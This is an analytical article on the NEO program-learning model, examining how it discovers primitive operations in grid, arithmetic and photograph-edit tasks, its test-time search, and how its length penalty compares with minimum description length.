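Baek and colleagues attribute this to the vector carrying information about y₁ instead of a rule. The number of available codes helps explain why the two kinds of baseline differ. On a ten-by-ten grid, an object can end up in as many as 100 cells. A codebook of 36 symbols is too small to give each cell its own symbol but large enough to do so for 11 moves, so training pushes the one-symbol model towards storing moves. The vector's sixteen continuous numbers can hold either an end position or a move. Both reproduce y₁ equally well, so the reconstruction error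 does not favour the move.

A single vector could in principle hold the rule, because two numbers, one for the horizontal shift and one for the vertical, describe every move in GridWorld, including the long ones. The penalty with strength β favours such a solution, since picking one of 11 moves takes about 3.5 bits and picking one of 100 cells takes about 6.6. At the β of 0.01 used in this experiment, the penalty was evidently too weak to produce it. A higher value might have produced some transfer, but it could also have made the reconstructions worse.

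In the group's later tests, NEO still led by a wide margin, but the baselines sometimes succeeded, which supports the view that these zeros depend on the set-up. On single-object BabyTheorist tasks with one hidden step, Baek and colleagues found that the continuous vector gave the right query result in 26.2% of cases and the one-symbol model in 75.5%, compared with 96.5% for NEO. With two hidden steps, the one-symbol model still reached 61.6%. The β for these tasks was five times as high, but the scenes, networks and test procedure also differed, so one can't attribute the improvement to the penalty.

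### Finding operations that never occurred alone

A high transfer score doesn't prove that a model has found the true primitives. Suppose its symbols stood for "up", "two down", "left" and "right". It could still move an object down one cell by applying "two down" and then "up", and it could build all 24 short moves in four steps or fewer. It could therefore do very well on new combinations without a symbol for "down".

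The researchers therefore measured the symbols directly, with a score they call primitiveness. It is the share of true primitives that some learned symbol reproduces. To calculate it, they apply each true operation once to a set of scenes, then try every symbol in the codebook on the same scenes:

primitiveness = (1/N) Σ max_a 1[ŷ_a = y].

N is the number of before-and-after pairs, and ŷ_a is the result of applying symbol a to the starting scene. The expression 1[ŷ_a = y] equals 1 if that result is exactly right and 0 otherwise, so the maximum over all symbols is 1 if at least one of them works. The model with "two down" in place of "down" would score 0.75, since it has no single symbol for one of the four operations.

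At α = 0.33, only "up" occurs alone in training. A model that stored each training change as a unit would have a symbol for only one of the four primitives and score 0.25. NEO scored 1.000, with symbols for all four, including the three that appeared in training only as parts of larger moves. This is the most direct evidence in GridWorld that NEO breaks composite moves into primitives.

Because the formula selects a working symbol separately for each scene, two symbols could together get a full score for "left" even if one worked only in half of the grid and the other only in the other half. The score also doesn't fall if the codebook contains extra composites alongside the primitives. However, when Baek and colleagues counted which operation each of NEO's six symbols reproduced at α = 0.33, they found a nearly one-to-one match between symbols and operations. "Left" therefore seems to have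 a symbol that works across the grid.

The researchers could make both measurements only because they had written the four operations themselves. Film of a real kitchen would come with no list of operations, so an observer would have to judge the rules by whether they transfer to new cases.

### What the one-symbol model's zero means

The one-symbol model can hardly express a change that was missing from its training data. If no training pair moved an object one cell to the left, nothing in training pushed any symbol towards that effect. The model applies only one symbol per change, so it can't combine symbols to produce the move. It has 36 symbols for 24 short moves, but the spare ones don't help without examples to give them a meaning. Its score of 0.000 on new combinations therefore follows almost directly from its design.

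At α = 1.00 the model practised all 24 short moves, including each single step on its own, and transferred 92.1% of them. It still scored 0.000 on longer programs of four to eight steps, because no single symbol moves an object that far. There are 120 distinct net moves of four to eight cells, more than three times the number of symbols in the model's codebook.

This score of 0.000 implies that practically all the longer test programs moved the object beyond the range of the training moves. A random program of four or more steps often contains steps that partly cancel out. For example, "up, down, down, down" moves an object just two cells down. If the test had contained many such programs, a model that had mastered every short move would have explained some of them with one symbol and scored above zero. NEO's success on the longer programs was therefore not an effect of cancelling steps.

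A more demanding comparison would let the one-symbol model apply several of its symbols in a row. Each of the 13 held-out moves can be made by applying at most three trained moves in a row. For instance, "down-left" followed by "up" gives "left", and "left-up" followed by "down-left" gives "two left". Eleven trained moves allow only 1,463 sequences of up to three, so a computer could try them all and keep one that reproduces the support pair. Some sequences would fail near the edge of the grid, but the model might still transfer to many new combinations using only stored composites.

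A baseline that chains composites would help separate two possible reasons for NEO's success. NEO builds a change from several steps, and it also learns steps that match the true operations. In the published comparison, NEO has both features and beats models with neither. Its primitiveness score shows that it has the small operations, but without the baseline, it remains unclear how much they contribute to its transfer scores.

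GridWorld also can't show whether NEO has learned to put operations in the right order. Away from the edges, the order of grid moves makes no difference to the result. NEO writes its explanation as an ordered program, but if the object moves two steps left and one up, any sequence of those three steps will pass the test. A test of order needs operations whose order affects the result. For example, if an object moves right by its own width and then turns 90 degrees, it may end up in a different place than if it had turned first, because turning can change its width.

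## Does the method work on numbers and photographs?

The order of operations makes no difference in the arithmetic experiment either, because multiplying by 2 and then by 5 gives the same result as multiplying by 5 and then by 2. Arithmetic is harder than GridWorld because NEO has to get every digit right and can't undo a wrong step. In GridWorld, an object that has moved too far left can move right again, but the hidden arithmetic operations only multiply, by 2, 3, 5 or 7. For the photographs, the researchers measured how close each result came to the right picture instead of counting exact matches, which is a less strict test.

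### Learning to multiply

The encoder turns each whole number into six short lists of numbers, apparently one for each digit. The executor therefore has to apply "times 3" digit by digit, carrying where needed, and a single mistake makes the result wrong.

Since order doesn't matter, programs of one to three steps amount to 34 different multiplications: 4 with one step, 10 with two and 20 with three. Training always includes the anchors, which repeat one operation three times and so multiply by 8, 27, 125 or 343. At α = 0.33, the split with the fewest programs in training, Baek and colleagues held out 16 of the 34, including the single steps "times 3" and "times 5". A learner can still work out both, because training includes "times 6" and "times 2", which differ by a factor of 3, and "times 35" and "times 7", which differ by a factor of 5.

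Baek and colleagues consider repeated multiplication harder to break into steps than the repeated moves in GridWorld, where interpolation could help. For example, multiplying 73 by 3 gives 219 and multiplying it by 27 gives 1,971, but the digits of 219 don't lie between those of 73 and 1,971 in any useful sense.

The table shows transferability, which here means the share of query numbers that a model got exactly right, averaged over three training runs. NEO-S is NEO with a search at test time.

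| α | Test programs | One symbol | NEO | NEO-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Trained | 0.668 | 0.792 | 0.809 |
| 0.33 | New combinations | 0.004 | 0.345 | 0.759 |
| 0.33 | Longer | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.524 |
| 0.66 | Trained | 0.572 | 0.731 | 0.939 |
| 0.66 | New combinations | 0.002 | 0.573 | 0.959 |
| 0.66 | Longer | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.696 |
| 1.00 | Trained | 0.475 | 0.675 | 0.954 |
| 1.00 | Longer | 0.004 | 0.023 | 0.707 |

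The two vector models transferred no more than 0.2% in any of these tests. NEO beat the one-symbol model even on trained multiplications, whereas the one-symbol model did better in GridWorld at α = 0.33. A likely reason is that multiplying by 5 three times is easier for a network to learn than multiplying by 125 at once.

NEO transferred 34.5% of new combinations at α = 0.33 and 57.3% at α = 0.66, far above the baselines but far below its 93.3% and 96.3% in GridWorld. It transferred only 2 to 4% of longer programs, which had four to six steps. At α = 0.33 it also reproduced only 4.5% of the support pairs for these longer programs. The refined vector reproduced 39.4%, but none of its answers carried over to the query number.

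### From 73 to 273,750

Baek and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a pair that starts at 73 and ends at 273,750. The hidden program is ×5 ×5 ×5 ×5 ×3 ×2, which produces these numbers on the way:

73 → 365 → 1,825 → 9,125 → 45,625 → 136,875 → 273,750.

NEO has to choose six operations and carry out six multiplications, the last on a six-digit number. The whole program multiplies by 3,750, more than ten times the largest multiplier in training, so the theory programmer was never trained on a target this far from its starting point.

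At the first step, 2, 3 and 5 are all correct choices and only 7 is wrong. Later steps leave less room for error, because a second 2, a second 3 or a fifth 5 would ruin the program. NEO also has no steps to spare, because the researchers set the maximum at six for this test. In GridWorld it always had at least two to spare.

### How NEO-S searches

NEO-S lets the theory programmer try many programs for the same pair instead of committing to one. The researchers set the number of tries, B, and the procedure runs as follows:

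1. The theory programmer produces its raw output v for the current state and the target. NEO-S converts the distance from v to each symbol e_j into a probability proportional to exp(−‖v − e_j‖² / T). T is the temperature.
2. NEO-S draws a symbol at random with these probabilities, and the executor applies it. This repeats up to the maximum number of steps, and the length rule then decides where the program ends.
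3. NEO-S repeats the whole process until it has B programs.
4. It keeps only the programs that reproduce the second scene of the support pair exactly. If there are none, it reports failure.
5. Among those that remain, it takes the program that occurs most often and runs it on the query scene.

The search leaves the trained network unchanged. The vote compares programs symbol by symbol, so "times 2, times 5" and "times 5, times 2" count as different candidates, even though either would work.

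With B = 1,024 samples, transfer on the longer multiplications rose from 0.038 to 0.524 at α = 0.33, from 0.019 to 0.696 at α = 0.66 and from 0.023 to 0.707 at α = 1.00. In GridWorld, where transfer was already high, 64 samples raised it from 0.845 to 0.907 on longer programs at α = 0.33. The single-code baselines didn't improve with more samples in GridWorld, as expected of models that can't combine their codes.

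### Had NEO already learned the operations?

Baek and colleagues infer from these gains that NEO had already learned the operations it needed but had trouble choosing them over a long sequence. They reason that search adds no knowledge, so if sampling alone turns a failure into a success, the executor must already have been able to carry out the right program. They also examined the codebook at α = 0.33 and found that NEO used only those of the 16 available symbols that matched the four true multiplications. These included "times 3" and "times 5", which never occurred alone in training.

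Counting the possible sequences supports the inference but also shows that the theory programmer may contribute little. The six factors of 3,750 can stand in 30 orders, all of them correct. Four operations allow 4,096 six-step sequences, so a sampler that chose at random among four perfect operations would find a correct sequence about once in 137 tries, or seven to eight times in 1,024. NEO-S could therefore solve this example with almost no guidance, provided the operations worked. Baek and colleagues also found that higher temperatures, which make the choice more random, improved its results on long programs, so the theory programmer's preferences were evidently a poor guide there.

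Blind sampling becomes impractical as programs get longer. Eight operations can form more than a billion ten-step sequences, and many changes could be produced by only a few of them. To learn such programs, a learner would need a theory programmer that could plan.

The same count suggests the operations weren't perfect. With four flawless symbols, 1,024 samples should reproduce nearly every support pair, but NEO-S reproduced only 62.0% of the pairs for longer programs at α = 0.33 and 79.9% at α = 1.00. Faulty multiplication could explain the shortfall. The theory programmer could also have given the right symbols such low probability that it rarely sampled them, or spare symbols could have used up many of the samples.

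The results on trained multiplications at α = 0.33 suggest that the errors come from the operations themselves. These programs have at most three steps, so 1,024 samples are unlikely to miss the right one by chance, yet search raised transfer only from 0.792 to 0.809. At α = 0.66, where "times 5" does occur alone, search raised transfer from 0.731 to 0.939. Choosing the right operations therefore can't have been the main difficulty in the harder α = 0.33 split. The results are averages over three training runs, so they don't show whether one run lacked an operation or all three made occasional mistakes.

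Arithmetic also provides an unusually clear test of whether NEO's symbols execute reliably. A whole number has only one prime factorisation, so no other combination of 2, 3, 5 and 7 multiplies to 3,750. If the symbols multiplied reliably, any program that reproduced the support pair would have the right factors and would work on every other number. But in the tests on longer programs, 9% to 15% of the programs that passed the support check failed on the query. Those failures must come from symbols that don't always multiply by the same amount.

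"Largely learned" is therefore a fairer description than "known", and it fits α = 0.66 and 1.00 better than 0.33. The inference needs further qualification because, in the group's later work BabyTheorist, Baek and colleagues identify learning the operations, not just choosing among them, as a major source of difficulty in scenes with a single object.

### What the search costs

NEO took 27.5 milliseconds to process a batch of 512 arithmetic problems on an RTX 4090 graphics card without search, 42.1 milliseconds with 8 samples, and 4,867.3 milliseconds with 1,024 samples, about 177 times as long as without search. The time rises more slowly than the number of samples at first, presumably because the card can process many of them in parallel. The full search averages less than 10 milliseconds per problem, which is fast for numbers of this size. But the networks are tiny, and each sample would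 take longer with a larger executor.

NEO without search is faster than the baseline that refines a continuous vector, which took 178.9 milliseconds per batch on the same problems. It is slower than the single-pass baselines, which took 12 to 13 milliseconds.

Baek and colleagues say NEO takes roughly twice as long to train as the single-pass baselines, but the ratio varies. Training on arithmetic took about 4 hours, compared with 2.8 for the baselines, and training on the photographs took about twice as long as the baselines did. In GridWorld the total times were almost equal because the researchers trained NEO for fewer passes through the data. These figures don't include search, which happens only after training.

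### Eight edits to small photographs

The CIFAR-10 photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels. The eight hidden edits include two brightness changes, which multiply the brightness by 1.5 or 0.5; hue shifts of 0.3 of a full turn round the colour wheel; a 90-degree clockwise rotation; and a grey square that masks the top-left quarter. Baek and colleagues trained the models on one or two edits and tested them on up to four. They left out any change that altered the pixels too little.

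The order of edits can matter here. If the grey square is added before the rotation, it ends up in the top-right quarter; if it is added afterwards, it stays in the top left. But the researchers fixed one standard order for each combination to avoid duplicates, so a model never had to tell two orders of the same edits apart. Like the GridWorld and arithmetic experiments, this one therefore doesn't test order.

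The standard order leaves 39 combinations of one or two edits. At α = 0.33, 18 of them are in training and 21 are held out. At least one held-out combination produces the same change as a training example, because a horizontal flip followed by a vertical flip gives the same picture as two rotations, which were in training. The longer programs are 79 combinations of three edits and 152 of four.

The researchers scored the results by L1 error, the average absolute difference between the predicted and the true pixel values:

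L1 = (1/N) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|,

where N is the number of pixel values in the picture. Lower is better, and zero would be an exact copy. These are the errors on the query photographs:

| Model | Trained edits, α = 0.33 | New combinations, α = 0.33 | Longer, α = 0.33 | New combinations, α = 0.66 | Longer, α = 0.66 | Longer, α = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
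| Continuous vector | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Refined vector | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| NEO | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Returning the starting photograph unchanged would give an error of 0.212 on new combinations and 0.271 on longer programs. At α = 0.33, NEO's error on new combinations is 43% lower than that, compared with about 25% lower for the best baseline. On longer programs, the reductions are 52% and 30%. NEO has a lower error than the baselines in every test on unfamiliar edits, and its lead is larger at α = 0.66.

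### What an error of 0.12 means

On the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale, an error of 0.12 means that pixel values are off by an average of about 31 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Part of that error probably comes from the encoder and decoder, which lose some detail. All the models had errors of 0.06 to 0.08 on the trained edits at α = 0.33, so it is perhaps better to compare NEO's 0.12 with that range than with zero.

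A slightly blurred copy of the right picture and a sharp copy with an edit missing can have the same average error. Suppose a photograph's top-left quarter differs from the grey of the mask by 0.24 on average. A model that left out the mask but got everything else right would have an error of only 0.06, because the other three quarters would match. In GridWorld, leaving out one move would count as a complete failure.

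This leniency also helps the baselines. If a hidden program brightens a photograph and then masks it, a model that only brightens it gets partial credit. The scoring therefore partly explains why the gap between NEO and the baselines is narrower for photographs than for grids, and the narrower gap doesn't show that NEO's steps are less useful for photographs.

Baek and colleagues show individual cases in which NEO breaks a new combination into sensible steps. In one, from α = 0.66, it explains a brightened and masked photograph as an increase in brightness followed by the mask, two edits that were never combined in training. In others, the number of steps it chooses matches the number of hidden edits. On the project page, they take the lower errors as support for the view that NEO explains pictures through executable edits. The examples illustrate that view well, but they don't show how often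 it holds across the test set.

The researchers report no NEO-S results for photographs. As described, the search keeps only programs whose output matches the target exactly. A decoded photograph would almost never match exactly, so the search would need to allow some error.

### Which hidden edits NEO recovered

At α = 0.33, five of the eight edits never appear alone in training: both brightness changes, both hue shifts and the rotation. A learner could still separate them. For instance, the rotation occurs with a horizontal flip, which also occurs by itself.

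Baek and colleagues report that NEO discovered three distinct primitive symbols in this split, so at least two of the five hidden edits had no symbol of their own. In GridWorld, by contrast, NEO recovered all three moves that never occurred alone. It did better on the image edits when training included more combinations. At α = 0.66, three edits never appear alone (lower brightness, one of the hue shifts and the rotation), and NEO recovered all three. At α = 1.00, every edit appears alone, and NEO recovered all eight.

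Even these matches are looser than those in GridWorld and arithmetic, where a symbol counted as "left" or "times 3" only if it gave exactly the right result. For the photographs, the researchers compared each symbol's output with the unchanged picture and with the result of every true edit, and assigned the symbol to whichever was closest. A symbol that rotates a photograph and also darkens it a little would still count as a rotation, even though applying it repeatedly would make the picture darker each time.

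The photographs provide good evidence that composing several learned steps gets closer to an unfamiliar edit than a single code does. They provide much weaker evidence than GridWorld that NEO has found the true operations, and no evidence that it can reproduce an edited photograph exactly. Because the researchers chose the edits themselves, they could have applied a stricter score by counting how often NEO's program contained the right ones.

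## What makes NEO learn small rules instead of whole sequences?

According to Baek and colleagues, NEO learns small rules because it favours the shortest accurate program. They base this on the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation of some data is the one that takes the least space to write down. They reason that favouring short programs will lead NEO to the primitives that are easiest to reuse. Spider's Web similarly reported that NEO is rewarded for explanations that are both accurate and short, which favours elementary rules over a growing catalogue of exceptions and ready-made answers.

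The published settings and tests don't support this account. In several successful experiments, the researchers either didn't penalise long programs or slightly favoured them. When they penalised length heavily, NEO stored composites.

### How the length weight changes the choice

The length rule ends a program at the point where λᵏ × error is smallest. Here k counts the steps executed so far. (Counting the starting scene as k = 1 multiplies every candidate by the same factor, so the choice stays the same.)

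Suppose one step leaves an error of 0.0100 and two steps leave an error of 0.0099. The two programs are almost equally accurate, and the weight can decide between them:

| λ | One step | Two steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.0120 | 0.0143 | One step |
| 1.0 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | Two steps |
| 0.95 | 0.0095 | 0.0089 | Two steps |

At λ = 1, the rule selects the smaller error regardless of length. At 1.2, it selects an extra step only if that step cuts the error by more than a sixth. At 0.95, it would select two steps even if their error were slightly larger than that of one step, up to about 0.0105.

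These margins are small compared with the difference in error between a right scene and a wrong one. An object in the wrong cell might produce an error of 0.80 and an object in the right cell an error of 0.01, so a weight near 1 would not cause the wrong scene to be chosen. The weight therefore matters mainly when the candidates have similar errors.

Early in training, the candidate scenes are all bad because NEO can't yet explain a pair in any number of steps. If an object moved left and down, for example, one step might leave an error of 0.80 and two steps an error of 0.78. With λ at 1.2, the rule picks the one-step scene (0.96 against 1.12). Only the selected scene contributes to the reconstruction error, so training then adjusts a single symbol to make the whole move. With λ at 0.95, the rule picks the two-step scene (0.70 against 0.76), and training adjusts two symbols that each produce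 part of the move.

A large weight also makes an existing composite harder to replace. If "left-and-down" explains the pair with an error of 0.0100, then at λ = 1.2 the length rule selects a two-step program only if its error is below 0.0083. This follows from how Baek and colleagues combine the length rule with training, though they don't describe it.

### The weights the researchers used

The NEO paper and the BabyTheorist paper both state the rule with λ above 1, so that longer programs count as worse. Their lists of settings give different values. The BabyTheorist paper calls its value a "length-control" coefficient, which appears to be λ. BabyTheorist arranges its tasks in levels, with longer programs at higher levels.

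| Experiment | λ | Length that the rule favours |
|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, α = 0.33 and 0.66 | 0.95 | Longer |
| GridWorld, α = 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither |
| Arithmetic, every α | 1.01, falling to 0.99 | Shorter, then longer |
| Photographs, α = 0.33 and 1.00 | 1.01 | Shorter |
| Photographs, α = 0.66 | 1.05, falling to 1.00 | Shorter, then neither |
| BabyTheorist, one object, Level 1 | 0.9, then 1.0 | Longer, then neither |
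| BabyTheorist, one object, Level 2 | 1.2 | Shorter |
| BabyTheorist, several objects, Level 1 | 0.9 | Longer |

In GridWorld at α = 0.33, NEO found symbols for all four directions with a weight of 0.95. A penalty on long programs can't have produced this result, because the rule slightly favoured long programs.

The photographs are the only domain in the NEO paper where λ never fell below 1. NEO also missed some of the hidden edits there at α = 0.33, but photographs differ from grids in too many other ways to attribute the misses to the weight. Most of the λ values for photographs are also so close to 1 that the rule would barely penalize length. At 1.01, an extra step needs to reduce the error by only 1%.

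The researchers also changed the weight, λ, during training, lowering it in one paper and raising it in the other. In the arithmetic tasks, λ falls from 1.01 to 0.99, apparently within the first tenth of training. Baek and colleagues write that a falling weight lets NEO first discover and stabilise its operations and then combine them into programs of suitable length. In the single-object BabyTheorist tasks, λ rises from 0.9 to 1.0 and then to 1.2, while the maximum program length increases from two steps to four. The runs at 1.2 started from networks already trained at 0.9, so NEO had a chance to form its operations before the heavy penalty applied. Neither paper compares its schedule with a constant weight.

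Short programs do have an advantage after training. In the BabyTheorist tests, for instance, Baek and colleagues had NEO choose the shortest exact match regardless of the value of λ. The popular account is therefore a fair description of how NEO chooses its final explanation, but by then training has already fixed what each symbol does.

### Changing the weight, the codebook and the grounding

Baek and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to find out what it contributes. They did this in GridWorld, apparently at α = 0.33, since the scores of their unmodified version match those from that split. The table gives primitiveness, the share of true operations that some symbol reproduces, along with the transfer scores:

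| Version of NEO | Primitiveness | Trained moves | New combinations | Longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 symbols, normal settings | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.933 | 0.845 |
| 6 symbols, no state grounding | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 36 symbols, normal settings | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.976 | 0.930 |
| 36 symbols, λ = 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.856 | 0.956 | 0.748 |
| 36 symbols, λ = 1.2 | 0.213 | 0.621 | 0.160 | 0.169 |

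NEO still found all four primitives with a codebook of 36 symbols, enough to give each of the 11 training moves its own. So its discovery of the four directions with six symbols probably wasn't just the result of having too few to store every move separately. NEO also transferred better with the larger codebook, especially on longer programs. Baek and colleagues don't explain the improvement. Perhaps a larger codebook gives each operation more chances to be assigned a symbol early in training.

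It isn't entirely clear which weight is the default in the 36-symbol run. The list of settings gives 0.95 for this split, while the ablation charts show results for 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Neither 0.95 nor 1.0 penalises length, so the conclusion is the same either way.

Raising the weight λ to 1.2 reversed the result. NEO's primitiveness fell to 0.213, below the 0.25 of a model that only stores the training moves. The researchers checked what each symbol did at this setting and found that many produced composite moves. At λ = 1.0, most symbols matched one of the four directions and a few produced short composites such as "right-and-down". At 0.8, the symbols matched the primitives. Baek and colleagues write in their caption to the chart for 1.2 that a larger weight shifts learning towards memorising short programs.

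This run also comes close to a comparison missing from the main experiments, a model that can chain several composites. At λ = 1.2, NEO could still apply more than one symbol per change, but its symbols were mostly the wrong ones. It transferred 16.0% of the new combinations, compared with zero for the one-symbol model and 97.6% for NEO with primitives. This suggests that a model needs steps of the right size as well as the ability to take several. The comparison is imperfect, however, because this version was poor even at using composites, transferring only 62.1% of the moves it had trained on, against 98.3% for the one-symbol model. Its training had also discouraged it from chaining composites.

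Baek and colleagues report that the average program length stayed close to the true length at both λ = 0.8 and λ = 1.0, so the lower weight does not seem to have filled NEO's programs with pointless detours, such as a move up followed by a move down. It did reduce transfer on longer programs, from 0.930 to 0.748. One of the results at 0.8 may be a misprint. On new combinations, the programs transferred in 95.6% of cases but reproduced their own support pairs in only 85.9%, whereas transfer is the lower of the two scores in all the main GridWorld results.

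Removing state grounding, the penalty that keeps each intermediate state close to the encoding of a valid scene, had the largest effect. Without it, NEO scored 0.000 and couldn't reproduce even the moves it was trained on. If the only problem had been meaningless intermediate states, NEO could still have reproduced the support pairs and then failed on the query. The ablation therefore shows that NEO needs grounding to learn anything in GridWorld, but not whether grounding also favours small operations over large ones, because no working model is left to examine. The score counts only perfect grids, so the predictions may have been closer than 0.000 suggests.

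The difficulty probably comes from chaining steps. The one-symbol model used no grounding penalty in GridWorld and still transferred almost all of its trained moves, but it takes only one step, so it has no intermediate states that could drift. In NEO, an error in the first intermediate state is passed into the next step.

These ablations cover one domain and one split, and the researchers report none for the arithmetic or the photographs. They also report no results for weights between 1.0 and 1.2, so it is unclear how large the penalty can get before NEO switches to composites.

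### Why favouring short programs can favour composites

The minimum description length principle charges for more than the length of programs. *A Probabilistic Approach to Lexical Semantic Knowledge Acquisition and Structural Disambiguation* credits the principle to Jorma Rissanen, who proposed it in 1978, and states it as a preference for the model with the shortest code for the model itself and for the data observed through it. *Minimum description length as an objective function for non-negative matrix factorization* (2019) gives the total as

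L(D, H) = L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of the data once the hypothesis is known. For a learner like NEO, the hypothesis is the dictionary of operations, including what each one does. The second term covers the programs that use the dictionary, together with any corrections where a program doesn't reproduce the scene exactly.

GridWorld's short programs show where the saving from small rules comes from. Suppose their 24 net moves are equally common. A dictionary with one symbol per move needs log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, to record the move in an observation. A dictionary of four primitives needs 2 bits per step, or about 4.7 bits for the average move of 2.33 steps. The code must also mark where each program ends, which adds about 1.5 bits if done efficiently, for a total of roughly 6.1.

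The primitives therefore make the programs longer, but they shrink the dictionary from 24 entries to 4. The reduction grows with the range of moves. To cover every move up to eight steps, a dictionary of whole moves needs 144 entries, while a dictionary of primitives still needs 4.

NEO's length rule penalizes steps but not dictionary entries. As long as the codebook has an unused entry, NEO can add a symbol for "left-and-down" without penalty and shorten every program that uses it by one step. If the length penalty is strong enough to matter, it pushes NEO towards such composites, as happened at λ = 1.2. The full principle would heavily penalize the catalogue of ready-made answers that Spider's Web described, but NEO's rule does not penalize it at all. Baek and colleagues do not give this explanation. It is an inference from their published settings and ablations, and no experiment has tested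 it directly.

NEO's rule also multiplies the error by a penalty for extra steps, whereas the full principle adds bits for each step, and the number added doesn't depend on the reconstruction's accuracy. At λ = 1.2, each step increases NEO's total by a fifth of the remaining error, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as the reconstruction improves. The rule is better understood as a way of choosing between candidates than as a measure of description length.

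### Charging for the dictionary

Programs that build libraries of reusable code usually include the missing charge. *LILO* (2023), which describes one such system, notes that these methods typically set their preference among libraries by description length, as they do for programs. The best-known example is DreamCoder, a system that learns to solve problems by writing programs. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, define the cost to minimise as

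−log P(L) − Σₓ log [P(x | ρₓ) · P(ρₓ | L)],

where L is the library, x is a task and ρₓ is the program that solves it. The first term is the description length of the library. The sum covers how well each program solves its task and how long the program is when written with that library. A new library entry has to shorten the programs by more than it adds to the first term.

*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (2022) expresses the same trade-off as the usefulness of a single new entry A:

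U(A) = −cost(A) + cost(programs before) − cost(programs after).

Suppose every operation counts as one unit. An entry for "left, then down" takes two units to define, and each use saves one unit by replacing two operations with one. The entry therefore gives a net saving from the third use onwards. Under NEO's rule, the same entry would be worth having from its first use.

A penalty on dictionary size still allows composites, and can even favour them. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) applies DreamCoder's approach to descriptions of the world before and after an event. The system tries to minimise the combined size of the library and the programs, plus a penalty for events left unexplained. One operation it discovered, MAIL, does in one step what takes two with the original library. Each use takes 6 bits instead of 10, so a few uses make up for the bits MAIL adds to the library.

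The same would happen in GridWorld if the moves were common enough. With 100,000 training pairs, a dictionary of whole moves would save about 154,000 bits on programs compared with the simple code for primitives above. A learner that minimised the total, dictionary included, would therefore keep all 24 moves unless each of the 20 extra entries took more than about 7,700 bits. A code that gave shorter labels to common sequences of primitives would lower that threshold. Adding a penalty for dictionary size to NEO wouldn't guarantee small rules, because the result would depend on how many bits each entry took and how often each move recurred.

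Composites are less of a problem for DreamCoder because programmers give it a set of basic operations at the start, and it keeps them when it adds composites. If a new task needs only half of a composite, DreamCoder can still use the basic operations. NEO isn't given any basic operations, so a composite it learns early may replace the primitives it needs.

Experiments with ordinary software also suggest that short code and a low description length are different goals. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) tested three objectives for a system that rewrites related programs to use a shared library: description length, the number of tokens (the small units that make up code), and a measure of how much the code branches. On six collections of solutions to programming problems, minimising description length also reduced the other two measures, but minimising either of them did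 not minimise description length.

### What else could favour small rules

If the length penalty doesn't explain NEO's primitives, something else in its design or training data must. The size of the codebook may have helped in the main experiments. At α = 0.33, NEO had 6 symbols for 11 training moves in GridWorld, 16 for 18 multiplications and 16 for 18 combinations of photograph edits, so it couldn't give every training change its own symbol. A fixed limit like this is a crude penalty on codebook size, because it has no effect until the codebook is full. But NEO also found GridWorld's primitives in the 36-symbol run, so it can find them without such a limit.

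State grounding prevents operations from becoming too small, at least in two of the domains. Baek and colleagues adopted the length rule partly because a fixed number of steps would force NEO to cut simple changes into needlessly small pieces. In GridWorld, grounding already makes that difficult, since an object can't stand halfway between two cells in a valid scene. Likewise, no whole-number multiplication applied twice equals "times 2". Grounding doesn't prevent such splitting in photographs, because two increases in brightness by a factor of about 1.22 have the same effect as one increase by 1.5, and the picture in between is valid. A mild penalty on length makes more sense for photographs, which is also where the researchers kept λ at 1 or above.

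Neither of these explains why NEO learns "down" rather than "down-and-left" when it has room for both. A likely reason is that the executor gets more practice with small operations, so it can learn them more accurately. If the 11 training moves in GridWorld are equally common, programs made of primitives use "down" ten times for every 11 pairs, "left" and "right" six times each, and "up" five times, while a symbol for one whole move is used once. A primitive that works for one pair also helps immediately with others. This helps only if training lets NEO try programs of several steps, which a weight of 1.2 discourages and a weight of 0.95 encourages.

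The photograph results fit this explanation. At α = 0.33, five edits never occurred alone in training, and each appeared in three to six training combinations. NEO missed at least two of them. At α = 0.66, three edits never occurred alone, and each appeared in six or seven combinations. NEO recovered all three. However, the larger training set also had about 400,000 more pairs and more edits that occurred alone, and the researchers used a different length weight, so the improvement can't be attributed to recurrence alone.

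## What happens with more objects and more kinds of change?

In November 2026 the KAIST group published BabyTheorist, a benchmark in which an object can move, turn and change colour within one program. No object did all three in NEO's first tests. Baek and colleagues explain their generator with the sequence "up, rotate, next colour", which is similar to the Down-Paint-Rotate sequence drawn in the NEO paper.

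### Steps that say which object and what happens to it

A BabyTheorist scene is a 15-by-15 grid with one, two or three coloured shapes on it. The shapes are irregular and may be solid, striped, hollow or chequered. Each step of a hidden program combines a selector, which picks the object or objects, with a primitive, which changes them. With one object, no selection is needed, and the basic primitives are a quarter turn, two flips, a change to the next colour in a fixed cycle, and moves in four directions.

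An object moves by its own width or height, so the order of steps matters. Take a shape two cells wide and four cells high whose top-left corner is in column 3. If it moves right and then turns, it moves two cells and that corner ends in column 5. If it turns first, it is four cells wide when it moves, so the corner ends in column 7. BabyTheorist therefore tests the order of steps, which the earlier experiments did not.

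Scenes with several objects add three relational primitives, which swap the main colours of two objects or align one object with another's row or column. Three more primitives hollow out a shape, fill it in or give it a border. The benchmark has four modes:

| Mode | Objects | How a step selects objects | Primitives | Possible three-step programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-A | 1 | No choice needed | 8 | 512 |
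| Single-B | 1 | No choice needed | 8, rising to 11 | 1,331 |
| Multi-A | 2 | By place in reading order | 11 | 10,648 |
| Multi-B | 3 | By order, colour, position, hollowness, or all at once | 11, rising to 14 | About 10.1 million |

The last column counts programs once all the primitives are available. Many of these programs would be invalid in a particular scene, for instance because an object would leave the grid.

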